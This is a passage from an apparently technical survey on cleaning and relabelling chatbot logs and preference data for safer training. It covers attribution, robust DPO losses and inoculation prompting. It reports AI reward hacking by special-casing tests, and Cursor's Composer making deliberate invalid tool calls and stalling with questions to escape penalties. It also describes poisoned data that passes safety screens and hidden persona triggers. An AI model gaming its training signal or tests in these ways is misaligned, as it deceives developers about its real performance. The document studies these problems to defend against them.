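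Careful labels helped more than filtering. A reward model trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered thumbs feedback raised this to only 89.2%. Crowdworkers had also labelled the test set, which gave their labels an advantage.

Selecting good answers did not make the chatbot safer either. Xu and colleagues trained another reward model on the crowdworker labels, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and existing safety datasets, and used it to label the logged responses. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot to repeat the good responses and avoid the bad ones. The reward model rated 90.4% of the chatbot's new responses as good, up from 83.3%, but the chatbot's safety score in the most adversarial conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Adding unsafe responses as further bad examples raised that score only to 64.8% and made the answers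 worse in general.

Rewriting the unsafe records worked much better. The researchers replaced each unsafe response with a polite suggestion to change the subject, which gave the model an example of what to say instead that deletion would not have provided. They also used the same suggestion as a bad example in harmless conversations so that the model wouldn't overuse it. The safety score rose to 99.6%, and the reward model's score stayed at 90.4%.

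### Learning from consistent trolls

Cross-validation breaks down when most labels are wrong, because the model then learns from the trolls and flags the helpers. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, gets around this by having several users rate each message. A statistical method called latent class analysis then estimates which of two classes each message belongs to and how each user tends to label each class. If users $1,\dots,m$ give a message the labels $z_1,\dots,z_m$, the probability that it belongs to class $c$ is

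$$P(c\mid z_1,\dots,z_m) \propto \pi_c \prod_{j=1}^{m} P_j(z_j\mid c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of messages in class $c$, and $P_j(z\mid c)$ is how often user $j$ gives the label $z$ to messages in that class.

Suppose four trolls reverse 95% of their labels and one helper gets 95% right. The trolls mark an unsafe message as safe, the helper marks it unsafe, and a majority vote wrongly labels it safe. But once the method has estimated the users' habits, each of the five labels favours "unsafe" by 19 to 1, and together they favour it by about 2.5 million to 1. A troll who reliably lies is as informative as a helper, so Ilagan corrects the labels without removing anything.

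The ratings alone can't show which group of users is lying, because they would fit equally well if the safe and unsafe classes were swapped along with the honest and lying groups. Ilagan assumes that the larger class is the safe one. In simulations where 90% of users were trolls, the method recovered the labels accurately when the trolls lied consistently, but sometimes did worse than a majority vote when they answered at random.

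The method also needs five times as many ratings as asking one user about each message. In a chatbot log, each response usually has a single rater, and collecting more ratings would mean showing people's private conversations to strangers.

### Tracing bad behaviour to training records

Attribution starts from a behaviour and works back to the records that encouraged it. Let $z'$ be an example of the bad behaviour, called a reference example, and let $L(z';\theta)$ be the model's loss on it, which is low when the model is likely to produce it. A training step of size $\eta$ on record $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z;\theta)$. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on $z'$ by

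$$L\big(z';\theta-\eta\nabla L(z;\theta)\big) - L(z';\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(z';\theta)^\top\nabla L(z;\theta)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ and makes the bad behaviour more likely. Many methods compare only the directions, so that a record doesn't rank highly just because its gradient is large. LESS, one such method, also compresses each gradient to save storage and adjusts for how the training algorithm scales its updates.

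In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested several methods by hiding each of three sets of 66 to 97 unsafe records among 10,000 harmless conversations. They scored the training data against 10 to 30 other unsafe examples, removed the 30 highest-scoring records, retrained the model and had GPT-4o judge its answers. The table shows how often those answers were fully harmful, averaged over the three sets. WildGuard is a language model trained to classify harmful content.

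| Training data | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 41% | 46% | 62% |
| WildGuard's top 30 removed | 45% | 44% | 57% |
| LESS's top 30 removed | 35% | 37% | 50% |
| Harmless records only | 33% | 37% | 50% |

Removing the records that LESS chose worked almost as well as removing all the unsafe ones. Perhaps a few records caused most of the harm, and the most obviously harmful text didn't always change the model most. But chance also plays a part, since on two of the three sets the 8-billion-parameter model gave fewer harmful answers after LESS removed 30 records than after training on harmless records only.

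WildGuard was better than LESS at finding the unsafe records. On a scale where 1 means ranking every unsafe record above every harmless one, WildGuard averaged 0.83, while LESS averaged 0.63 to 0.70 depending on the model. When Jiao and colleagues added 66 to 121 refusals of harmful requests to the data, WildGuard still scored 0.82, but LESS fell to between 0.37 and 0.52 because it misclassified many refusals as unsafe answers. Removing those records would delete the examples that teach the model to refuse. The researchers did not repeat the retraining test with refusals in the data.

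LESS also depended on carefully chosen reference examples. When Jiao and colleagues instead used the trained Pythia model's own unsafe answers, LESS's average score fell from 0.70 to 0.04. A developer therefore can't rely on using a bad answer to find the records that caused it. Scoring the data for the largest model took 9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 24 hours to train the model.

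Methods that use more computation can predict the effect of removing data far more accurately. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods' predictions with the results of retraining GPT-2 400 times. Predictions made by tracing influence back through every step of training had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. Two methods that use less computation and only one saved copy of the model had correlations of 0.26 and 0.18.

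Quirke and colleagues also describe using attribution against emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that a model can pick up from narrowly harmful training data. A language model scored answers for this misbehaviour, and attribution traced the misbehaviour to particular training records. Removing those records reduced it as much as filtering with WildGuard did, and in some cases more.

### Thirteen ways to clean preference pairs

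*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four public preference datasets. For each method, Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the cleaned data and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The table shows each method's average score over the four datasets. Without cleaning, the average was 5.73.

| Evidence | Remove | Reverse the label |
|---|---|---|
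| Most of six reward models disagree with the label | 6.71 | 4.92 |
| Prompt adds little variety | 6.13 | – |
| Prompt is too simple | 6.07 | – |
| Prompt explains the two responses about equally well, or the rejected one better | 5.92 | 5.03 |
| Reward models trained on the same data see little or no advantage | 5.81 | 5.17 |
| GPT-4o disagrees with the label | 5.72 | 5.20 |
| Prompt doesn't help predict the preferred response, or makes it too easy | 4.97 | – |
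| All six reward models disagree with the label | 4.70 | 4.86 |

Removing pairs by majority vote was the only method that beat the uncleaned data on all four datasets. It also raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm, including all four that used the loss Chowdhury and colleagues designed for random flips. So a developer who uses a robust loss can still benefit from filtering.

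Reversing labels usually did worse than removing the same pairs. Yeh and Li examined 50 pairs that the majority vote had flagged in one dataset. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Neither response to such a prompt is very useful, so reversing the label doesn't help.

The low score for the unanimous vote is harder to explain. The unanimous vote flags only a subset of the pairs that the majority vote flags, presumably the clearest mistakes, yet removing them gave the lowest score in the table. Factors other than label quality must also affect these scores. For two types of evidence, Yeh and Li tried removing or reversing 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the data and reported the best result, which inflates those methods' scores. Using one reward model to evaluate filtering by six others may also favour the majority vote if the models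 tend to score responses similarly. Yeh and Li did not measure safety separately, and without known correct labels they couldn't tell how many of the removed pairs were mislabelled.

### Learning every night from users' reactions

A filter's mistakes can compound when a model learns continually, because each day's log comes from a model trained on what the filter accepted on previous days. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this in 127 simulated runs lasting up to a year. Each day, a small Qwen3 model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night, the model trained on the attempts a judge had accepted.

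Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model must find and buy a product that fits a request. Scores run from 0 to 100 on tasks kept out of training. The untrained model scored about 13, mainly because it usually ran out of steps before buying anything. The first experiment compared several judges over 14 days.

| Judge | Evidence | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score | 63 |
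| Stated verdict | The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| Self, with reaction | The model's own view and the user's words | 23 |
| Self | The model's own view | 27 |
| None | No training | 14 |

The models that judged themselves improved quickly, averaging 45 to 55 after a week, then lost most of the gain. In year-long runs, those that were also given the user's reaction ended at an average of 5, while a model trained on true outcomes ended at 61. Three alternative adapter designs, meant to protect earlier learning, did not stop the decline.

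Kongsilp then built a separate model to interpret the user's reactions. It received the request, the user's words and what the user did next, but never the result. This model stayed fixed throughout a run, so the shopping model couldn't change how it was judged.

The first version learned mostly from the WildChat reactions that Peng and colleagues labelled. With a simulated user who reacted plainly, it led to an average score of 40 on day 14, compared with 16 for self-judging with the reaction and 62 for true outcomes. It accepted at most seven attempts in any run.

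For the second version, a larger language model labelled the training data, which included invented examples of sarcasm and grudging acceptance. Kongsilp also made the simulated users more realistic, so some now thanked the model politely after it failed. Two of the five runs reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered. In one of those three, the model bought nothing for a shopper who wanted loafers, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying, and the reader gave the attempt its top score.

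The third version decides whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict is good. In a test on recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. The third version's instructions included an example almost identical to the loafers case, so the test was not fully independent. Four of the five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored using true outcomes. The fifth accepted one polite give-up on the first night and fell to 0.

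Across 97 WebShop runs, the share of accepted attempts that had failed had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the score on day 14. This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures for the judge to accept. Leaving out the runs judged by true outcome weakens the correlation to −0.61.

The first night is better evidence, because every model started from about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reaction reader, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and that run had never accepted anything. The comparison with true outcomes is less clean, because with all the other judges the model got a second try after a rejected attempt, and successful retries became extra training data.

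The WebShop users knew whether they had got what they wanted. Kongsilp also tested the third reader on τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights and thanked it even though it had failed to do so. About 80% of the conversations the reader accepted were failures of this kind. The reader had interpreted the customers correctly, but the customers were sincerely mistaken, like the user in Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden error message.

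After 30 days, the larger model's success rate in airline tasks had fallen from 25% to 2%. The rate rose from 28% to 35% when the judge used true outcomes. The smaller model barely changed on the tasks it practised.

### How strict a filter should be

A stricter filter leaves cleaner data, but less of it. Suppose a record is right with probability $q$, and that training on it does an amount of good $b$ if it is right and an amount of harm $c$ if it is wrong. The record is worth keeping when

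$$q\,b > (1-q)\,c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a wrong record does as much harm as nine correct ones do good, the filter should keep only records that are more than 90% likely to be correct.

Both quantities change during training. In Kongsilp's runs, a reaction reader accepted at most six attempts on the first night, so one bad attempt could make up much of the training data. That is a reason to be very strict at the start, but strictness can do harm later if good examples are scarce. The third reader accepted only about two attempts a day and missed nearly nine in ten of the model's successes. Its four surviving runs trained on 90 to 98% correct examples, yet their scores fell from 53–60 on day 14 to 9–22 on day 60. Models trained on true outcomes, with about 20 examples a day, stayed near 62.

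A shortage of examples may not explain the whole decline, since most runs with the first reader kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer. Kongsilp suggests testing this by training a model on just two verified successes a day.

The best amount to remove also depends on the dataset. When Yeh and Li removed the HH-RLHF pairs with the smallest reward gap, the average score peaked at 6.33 with 30% removed, compared with 6.00 for the full data. In UltraFeedback, every cut lowered the score, from 4.11 for the full data to 3.99 with 10% removed and 3.73 with 40% removed.

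A filter can also change which skills the model practises. When a filter used true outcomes to keep only the customer-service model's successful conversations, about three quarters of them were about airlines, because the model succeeded there most often. The larger model improved on airline tasks, but its success rate on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%.

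## Why a filtered dataset can still produce an unsafe model

The case for filtering rests on four premises:

1. Bad behaviour comes from identifiable bad records.
2. The filter can recognise those records.
3. Removing them leaves the other lessons in the data intact.
4. The model cannot influence which records the filter removes.

If all four assumptions were true, deleting the bad records would produce the same model as training on a log that never contained them, but each assumption can fail.

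### Bad behaviour from good answers

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) produced bad behaviour from a dataset with no bad answers. They studied reward hacking, which here means writing code to pass a task's tests instead of solving the task. Each coding problem came with several tests, one of which expected the wrong result. A program could pass them all only by treating that test's input as a special case.

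The researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it special-cased in 28% of its answers. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks that they or a language model found, which left 146 honest answers. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these answers without the instruction. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than it had before training. When they kept the instruction during training, hacking fell.

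The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers, since training on these records teaches the reasoning as well as the answers. Half of the reasoning passages contained a mention of the tests, 32% a stated intention to pass them, and 20% a note that one test was wrong. In one case, the reasoning included the option of working around a faulty test for a function that finds the smallest of three numbers, but the model then wrote the correct function.

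The same data also increased hacking in GPT-4o. It reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, but training with the instruction left in reduced it more. The researchers tested only one kind of coding task and did not train on the answers without the reasoning, so they haven't isolated the reasoning's effect. They also doubt that this mechanism explains why leading models hack today. But a developer who strips the original instructions from logged conversations before training makes a similar change to the data.

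Harm can also be spread thinly through a dataset. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic records of an AI agent using tools. Some of those records came from an agent prompted to act badly, and the models still became misaligned after its harmful actions were removed. The paper suggests, but does not prove, that the tendency remains in the choice of tools or the order of calls.

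*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) reported a stress test in which Claude wrote training data that passed a safety screen but still made a small research model misaligned. In November, *Homeopathic Learning* showed that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data that does little on its own. Scoring each record separately cannot capture this effect, because it depends on the rest of the data.

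### A filter that learns from the data it cleans

None of the SafetyMix filters helped when half the users were reliable and the other half sent only disguised unsafe messages and marked them safe. The table gives Ju and colleagues' results for three of the filters.

| Method | Bad records caught | Share of removed records that were bad | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | – | 21% |
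| Remove suspicious records | 12% | 29% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 63% | 100% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users and records | 63% | 68% | 28% |
| Remove exactly the bad records | 100% | 100% | 5% |

The error rate weights safe and unsafe messages equally, so a classifier that labeled every message safe would have an error rate of 50%. An error rate of 38% could mean that the classifier misses about three quarters of unsafe messages and makes no mistakes on safe ones.

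These filters learn what unsafe text looks like from the log. The reliable users send only ordinary messages, so every disguised unsafe message in the log is labelled "safe", and a model trained on the log learns to classify such messages as safe. Ju and colleagues suggest that the problem arises partly because the log lacks correctly labelled hard examples and partly because all the errors run in the same direction, with unsafe messages labelled as safe.

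The researchers' suggestion that filtering removed good data explains why removing suspicious records failed, but not why removing suspicious users did. Removing users deleted only bad records but still raised the error rate from 21% to 38%. The bad records that remained probably came from users whose messages the model was most likely to classify as safe. The researchers also used 24 held-out records to set the filter's threshold and decide when to stop training. If those records contained the same wrong labels, a classifier that missed unsafe messages could still look accurate.

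A developer can avoid this problem by judging the log with a classifier trained on other data, or by having trusted people label some of the difficult cases. Poisoning by votes causes a similar problem, because the log may contain no honest feedback on the topic the attacker targets.

The effects of bad records that a filter misses can also be hard to detect in the trained model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, as in a coding task. Some of this effect remained with 5% insecure code. A developer who removed most of the bad code and ran only the standard test could wrongly conclude that the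 filter had worked.

### What the deleted records would have taught

Deleting harmful text also deletes users' votes on it, so the remaining votes can favour the opposite behaviour. Suppose a log contains 120 votes on answers to dangerous requests. Users marked harmful instructions bad 60 times and good 10 times. They marked refusals good 20 times and bad 30 times, because people who want dangerous help often dislike being refused. In total, 80 votes favour refusing and 40 favour complying. Deleting all the harmful instructions leaves only the votes on refusals, so the majority now favours complying, by 30 to 20, even though every remaining response is harmless.

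Filtering can remove even more from preference data. In the earlier log of 1,000 pairs, each of the 150 pairs about dangerous requests includes one harmful response, so the same filter would delete them all. With those pairs and random errors in 10% of labels, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective refused almost every time. Without them, no pairs directly train the model to refuse, and it at best keeps the reference model's 90% refusal rate. If the reward learned from the other 850 pairs favours compliance in general, by just 0.3 points on dangerous requests, the refusal rate falls to 31% at $\beta = 0.1$.

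Even perfectly accurate deletion has a drawback, because it leaves less data to learn from. Ju and colleagues say this is why, in the main SafetyMix test, training after removing exactly the bad records still gave twice the error rate of training on a log from reliable users only.

Harmful text may also help a model distinguish harm from other things. *Homeopathic Learning* cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which increasing the amount of toxic text in pretraining made toxicity less entangled with other features. That should make toxicity easier to suppress later.

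### When the model learns what gets discarded

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns from its own users, so each version helps produce the data that trains the next. Jackson and colleagues described the process in March 2026. The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, and updates the model. Cursor then runs a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases the new version if it finds no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps nearly all the training data on-policy.

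Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error.

Cursor's model Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded records that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded records never led to a penalty.

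A simple scoring rule shows the incentive. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and a discarded record counts as 0. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, a real attempt is worth on average

$$p\cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p-1$$

The expected value of an attempt is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.2$, an attempt is worth −0.6, so a broken call is the better choice. Discarding records of broken calls favours them indirectly. Each penalty for an ordinary failure makes a real attempt less likely, and some of the lost probability moves to broken calls, which training never penalises.

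The filter also makes the model look more successful in the log than it is in use. Suppose the model solves 20 of 100 hard tasks and makes broken calls on 60 of the 80 it fails. Filtering out those 60 leaves 20 successes and 20 failures, so the log shows a 50% success rate, although users still get working code for only 20% of the tasks.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. Under the scoring rule above, a broken call would now score −1, which is never higher than the score for a real attempt.

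Composer also learned to avoid penalties by asking questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written, so it began to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask instead of editing never reversed. The rate of editing would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed this through monitoring and adjusted the reward. A review of discarded records could not have revealed the problem, because the model had never made the edits it was avoiding.

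Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation because people who need working code complain when they don't get it, which in effect makes each attempt a bug report. This argument is reasonable when the complaints reach the training data, but in the case of the broken calls, the filter had removed the evidence.

Training on a fixed log written by another model avoids this problem, at least for one round. The problem returns once the developer releases the new model and collects its conversations, as happened every day in the nightly-learning simulations.

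### Keeping bad examples with correct labels

Keeping bad records as negative examples, instead of deleting them, lets the model learn from them and means that every kind of failure is penalised. This requires a loss that uses the labels, such as KTO or DPO.

A negative example shows the model what to avoid, but not what to do instead. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with a working script 50% of the time and a written guide 40% of the time, and refuses the remaining 10%. If training eliminates the script without changing the relative odds of the other two responses, the model will give the guide 80% of the time and refuse 20%. This may be why adding unsafe responses as bad examples did little to make Meta's BlenderBot 3 safer, while replacing them with a safe reply worked well.

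A filter's mistakes also do more harm when it relabels records than when it deletes them. Marking a good answer as bad trains the model against that answer, whereas deleting it only loses one example. Labeling records as negative examples is therefore safest when a program can verify the failure, such as an invalid tool call, and riskier when the filter relies on another model's rating.

### Auditing the data before and after filtering

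A developer can log why the filter removed each record and compare removal rates across topics, users, task difficulty and model versions. If invalid calls rise from 2% to 10% on hard tasks after an update but stay at 2% on easy ones, the model may have learned to get hard tasks filtered out by making invalid calls. People should also read a random sample of the removed records to find any useful refusals or correctly labelled harmful answers.

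The records that remain after filtering also need an audit. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to audit preference data using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The method groups related features and measures which groups are more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones. These differences predict what DPO will reinforce.

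They applied this to Dolci, a widely used public preference dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B. The predicted changes closely matched those after training across broad groups of similar responses, with an $R^2$ of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit), but the $R^2$ was only 0.58 for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. Many of those prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, so harmful behavior that a model learns only for rare situations is harder to predict.

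The audit identified refusals as something DPO would change, and the trained model scored lower on safety than the original model, even though nobody had poisoned the dataset. In one example, the original model refused an unsafe request and redirected the user, while the trained model followed the request more closely and added disclaimers. Running such an audit on the full training mixture before and after filtering would show whether the filter had removed a bias or strengthened it.

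### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also keep a bad example and change the instruction paired with it during training. In inoculation prompting, they train the model with a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave that prompt out when people use the model. In an example from Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in October 2025, researchers trained a model on answers that cheated on tests, using prompts that requested the cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat.

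The prompt works by making the bad answer less surprising, so training on that answer changes the model less. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the model gives the bad one with probability $p$. A gradient step on the imitation loss, $-\log p$, raises the log-odds of the bad answer in proportion to $1-p$. This factor is 0.95 if the model cheats 5% of the time under an ordinary prompt, but only 0.20 if a prompt that asks for cheating raises the rate to 80%.

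Bhalla and colleagues express the idea for any unwanted trait $u$. Let $P_u$ be the inoculation prompt and $c_u(x,y)$ a score for how strongly a response shows the trait. The prompt accounts for the trait if

$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,P_u)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\approx\lambda\log c_u(x,y)$$

where the positive number $\lambda$ measures the strength of the effect. Training under $P_u$ then mainly teaches whatever else distinguishes the response.

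The same reasoning explains the experiment with 146 honest answers. The model produced them under an instruction to pass the tests at any cost, which accounted for their focus on the tests. Training on the answers without that instruction taught the model to focus on tests even when not told to. Azarbal also describes the opposite method, recontextualization, in which the model answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour and is then trained on those answers with more permissive instructions.

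Bhalla and colleagues compared inoculation with other remedies by planting a trait, such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins, in 5% of the data at both stages of training. Three remedies usually reduced the trait substantially: inoculation, subtracting a score for the trait from the reward, and strengthening the trait inside the model during training, which reduced the pressure on the model to learn it. Removing individual tokens associated with the trait was less reliable for diffuse traits such as overconfidence.

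Inoculation depends on finding a prompt that brings out the behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that stronger prompts protect better, but its own prompts often failed to produce harmful behaviour, perhaps because the model refused. The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment in a production setting. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work by Wong and colleagues that found only partial protection against reward hacking.

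The inoculation prompt can also become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset of mostly harmless conversations that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all given to requests for an unusual answer format. After ordinary training, models said they were Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When they removed the instruction after training, seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler no more than 1% of the time. Restoring it raised the rate to nearly 100% in the models where inoculation had worked. Even telling a model never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back.

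In another experiment, training on the model's own answers reduced this problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When tested with that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% of the time if another model had written them. This is a drawback of old logs, whose answers often come from a different model.

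*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes giving the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. To make the trigger narrower, clean examples receive neutral prompts, unrelated statements, or instructions that oppose the trait. The developer therefore still needs a reliable filter to tell which examples are clean.

### Where filtering is still worthwhile

Deletion works well when the harm is confined to recognisable records. Removing exactly the bad records cut the SafetyMix error rate from 21% to 5%, even in the case where every filter failed. Bhalla and colleagues did not test removing whole records in the experiment with planted traits, because deleting the poisoned ones would have restored the ordinary training data.

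The case for filtering is strongest in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates every example. Countdown-Code (2026) is a small test environment in which a model can either solve a maths problem or tamper with the tests. In experiments with it, a small fraction of reward-hacking examples in the fine-tuning data was enough to teach models to hack. Developers should remove or rewrite such records before fine-tuning, even if a later stage can use them as negative examples.

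Filtering can also keep knowledge out of a model, which a negative label cannot do. Training a model on weapon-making instructions labeled as bad makes it less likely to repeat them, but still exposes it to their content. In August 2025, Anthropic described experiments on removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data.

For logged feedback, a filter is most useful when its judgements come from outside the log and the model cannot affect what the filter removes. The developer still has to test the trained model, including with prompts that resemble the records the filter was meant to catch. Dubiński and colleagues found models that had passed the standard tests but misbehaved on such prompts.

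## Robust losses: learning while some labels are wrong

Unlike a filter, which has to decide which records are bad, a robust loss keeps most or all of the log and changes how much each label counts. The aim is to train a model close to the one that correct labels would have produced. Most of these losses modify DPO. Let $m$ be the margin in favour of the order recorded in the log, which is positive when the model agrees with the label, and let $L(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ be the ordinary DPO loss on one pair.

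### Corrections for random flips

Suppose chance reverses each label with a known probability $\varepsilon$. The model's probability for the logged order is then $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)$, and the most direct correction is to train on the negative logarithm of that sum. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, takes the logarithms first and averages them afterwards:

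$$L_{\mathrm{cons}}(m)=(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m)+\varepsilon\,L(-m)$$

This is label smoothing. It replaces "A is better" with "A is better with probability $1-\varepsilon$".

Chowdhury and colleagues object that neither loss, averaged over the flips, equals the loss on clean labels. They therefore look for a loss $\hat L$ that does. It has to satisfy two equations, one for each possible true order:

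$$(1-\varepsilon)\hat L(m)+\varepsilon\hat L(-m)=L(m),\qquad (1-\varepsilon)\hat L(-m)+\varepsilon\hat L(m)=L(-m)$$

Multiplying the first by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, gives the robust DPO loss:

$$\hat L(m)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m)-\varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

A model that favours the right order by a margin of 2 has a clean loss of 0.127. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, its robust loss on a correct label is $(0.8\times0.127-0.2\times2.127)/0.6=-0.540$. On a randomly reversed label, the logged order has a margin of −2, so the robust loss is $(0.8\times2.127-0.2\times0.127)/0.6=2.794$. Four in five labels are correct, so the average is $0.8\times(-0.540)+0.2\times2.794=0.127$, which equals the clean loss. Conservative DPO averages 0.767 on the same labels.

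The losses also lead to different margins. For a pair whose true order is certain, ordinary DPO on the noisy labels minimises $0.8\,L(m)+0.2\,L(-m)$, which is lowest where $\sigma(m)=0.8$, at a margin of $\log 4=1.39$. Conservative DPO smooths these already noisy labels, which reduces the weight on the right order to $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$ and the margin to $\log(0.68/0.32)=0.75$. Under robust DPO the weight is 1 and the margin keeps growing, as it would with clean labels. The direct correction also has the same optimum as clean training, although its average value is different.

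All these margins favour the right response. At $\beta=0.1$, even a margin of 0.75 multiplies the odds of that response by about 1,900. Random label flips weaken a preference without reversing it, so a correction can at most restore its strength.

### The price of an unbiased loss

In robust DPO, large opposing pushes cancel to give the right average. At a margin of 3, again with $\varepsilon=0.2$, a correct label pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.38 and a reversed label pushes it down with a weight of 1.29. The corresponding weights in ordinary DPO are 0.047 and 0.953. Because correct labels are four times as common, the average push per label in robust DPO is 0.047, exactly what clean labels would give.

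The cancellation needs many similar pairs, but each pair usually appears only once in a chatbot log. On a single pair, the robust loss has no minimum. It falls from −0.54 at a margin of 2 to −1.66 at 5 and −3.33 at 10, so a model large enough to memorise its data can keep lowering the loss by increasing the margin on every label, including the wrong ones. The conservative DPO loss on a single pair is lowest at a margin of 1.39, whether the label is right or wrong. Conservative DPO is more biased than the robust loss, but it limits how much the model can learn from any one wrong label.

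The noise in the robust loss grows quickly as the flip rate nears one half. Its variance on a pair is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,m^2}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

At a margin of 2, the standard deviation of the corrected loss on a single pair is 1.3 for $\varepsilon=0.2$, 4.9 for 0.4 and about 10 for 0.45. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the variance stays bounded without the division by $1-2\varepsilon$, and that omitting it doesn't change where the minimum is. But omitting it also shrinks the signal by the same factor, so the signal is no easier to detect. Their error bound grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so at 40% flips the same guarantee takes about 25 times as many pairs as with clean labels.

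The developer also has to supply $\varepsilon$. Chowdhury and colleagues treat it as known in the theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. When they added a lot of noise in their tests on film-review sentiment and HH-RLHF, robust DPO performed better than ordinary or conservative DPO.

### An offset for each pair

The remaining methods don't need a single flip rate. Bukharin and colleagues, whose model of corruption adds an offset to the reward gap of a few pairs, estimate those offsets during training. Their method, R³M, adds an offset $\delta_i$ to each margin and charges for its size:

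$$\min_{\delta_i}\; -\log\sigma(m_i+\delta_i)+\lambda\,|\delta_i| \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta_i=\max\big\{\log(1/\lambda-1)-m_i,\;0\big\}$$

The formula takes very little computation. With $\lambda=0.2$, any label whose margin is below 1.39 gets an offset that brings the total up to 1.39. A label that contradicts the model by 3 has a margin of −3, so it gets an offset of 4.39, and its push falls from 0.953 to 0.2. No label can push with a weight above $\lambda$, so the offsets cap each record's influence. Margins start at zero, where the ordinary push is 0.5, so at first the cap applies equally to right and wrong labels. It starts to favour the right ones only once the model has learned something from the majority.

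Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M on simulated robots, with annotators who erred on close calls or gave too much weight to the last few moments. R³M beat standard reward learning on every task. A version of R³M for DPO also beat standard DPO on dialogue and summarisation with Llama-2 7B, with Claude 3 as the judge.

Their theorem shows that a small number of bad labels can do only limited damage when rewards and offsets are bounded, but it doesn't show that estimating the offsets helps. It sets the penalty to $1/n$ in an objective that averages the loss over $n$ pairs. As written, that is the same as $\lambda=1$ for each pair, and at that value the formula makes every offset zero, so the theorem describes ordinary training.

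### Symmetric losses

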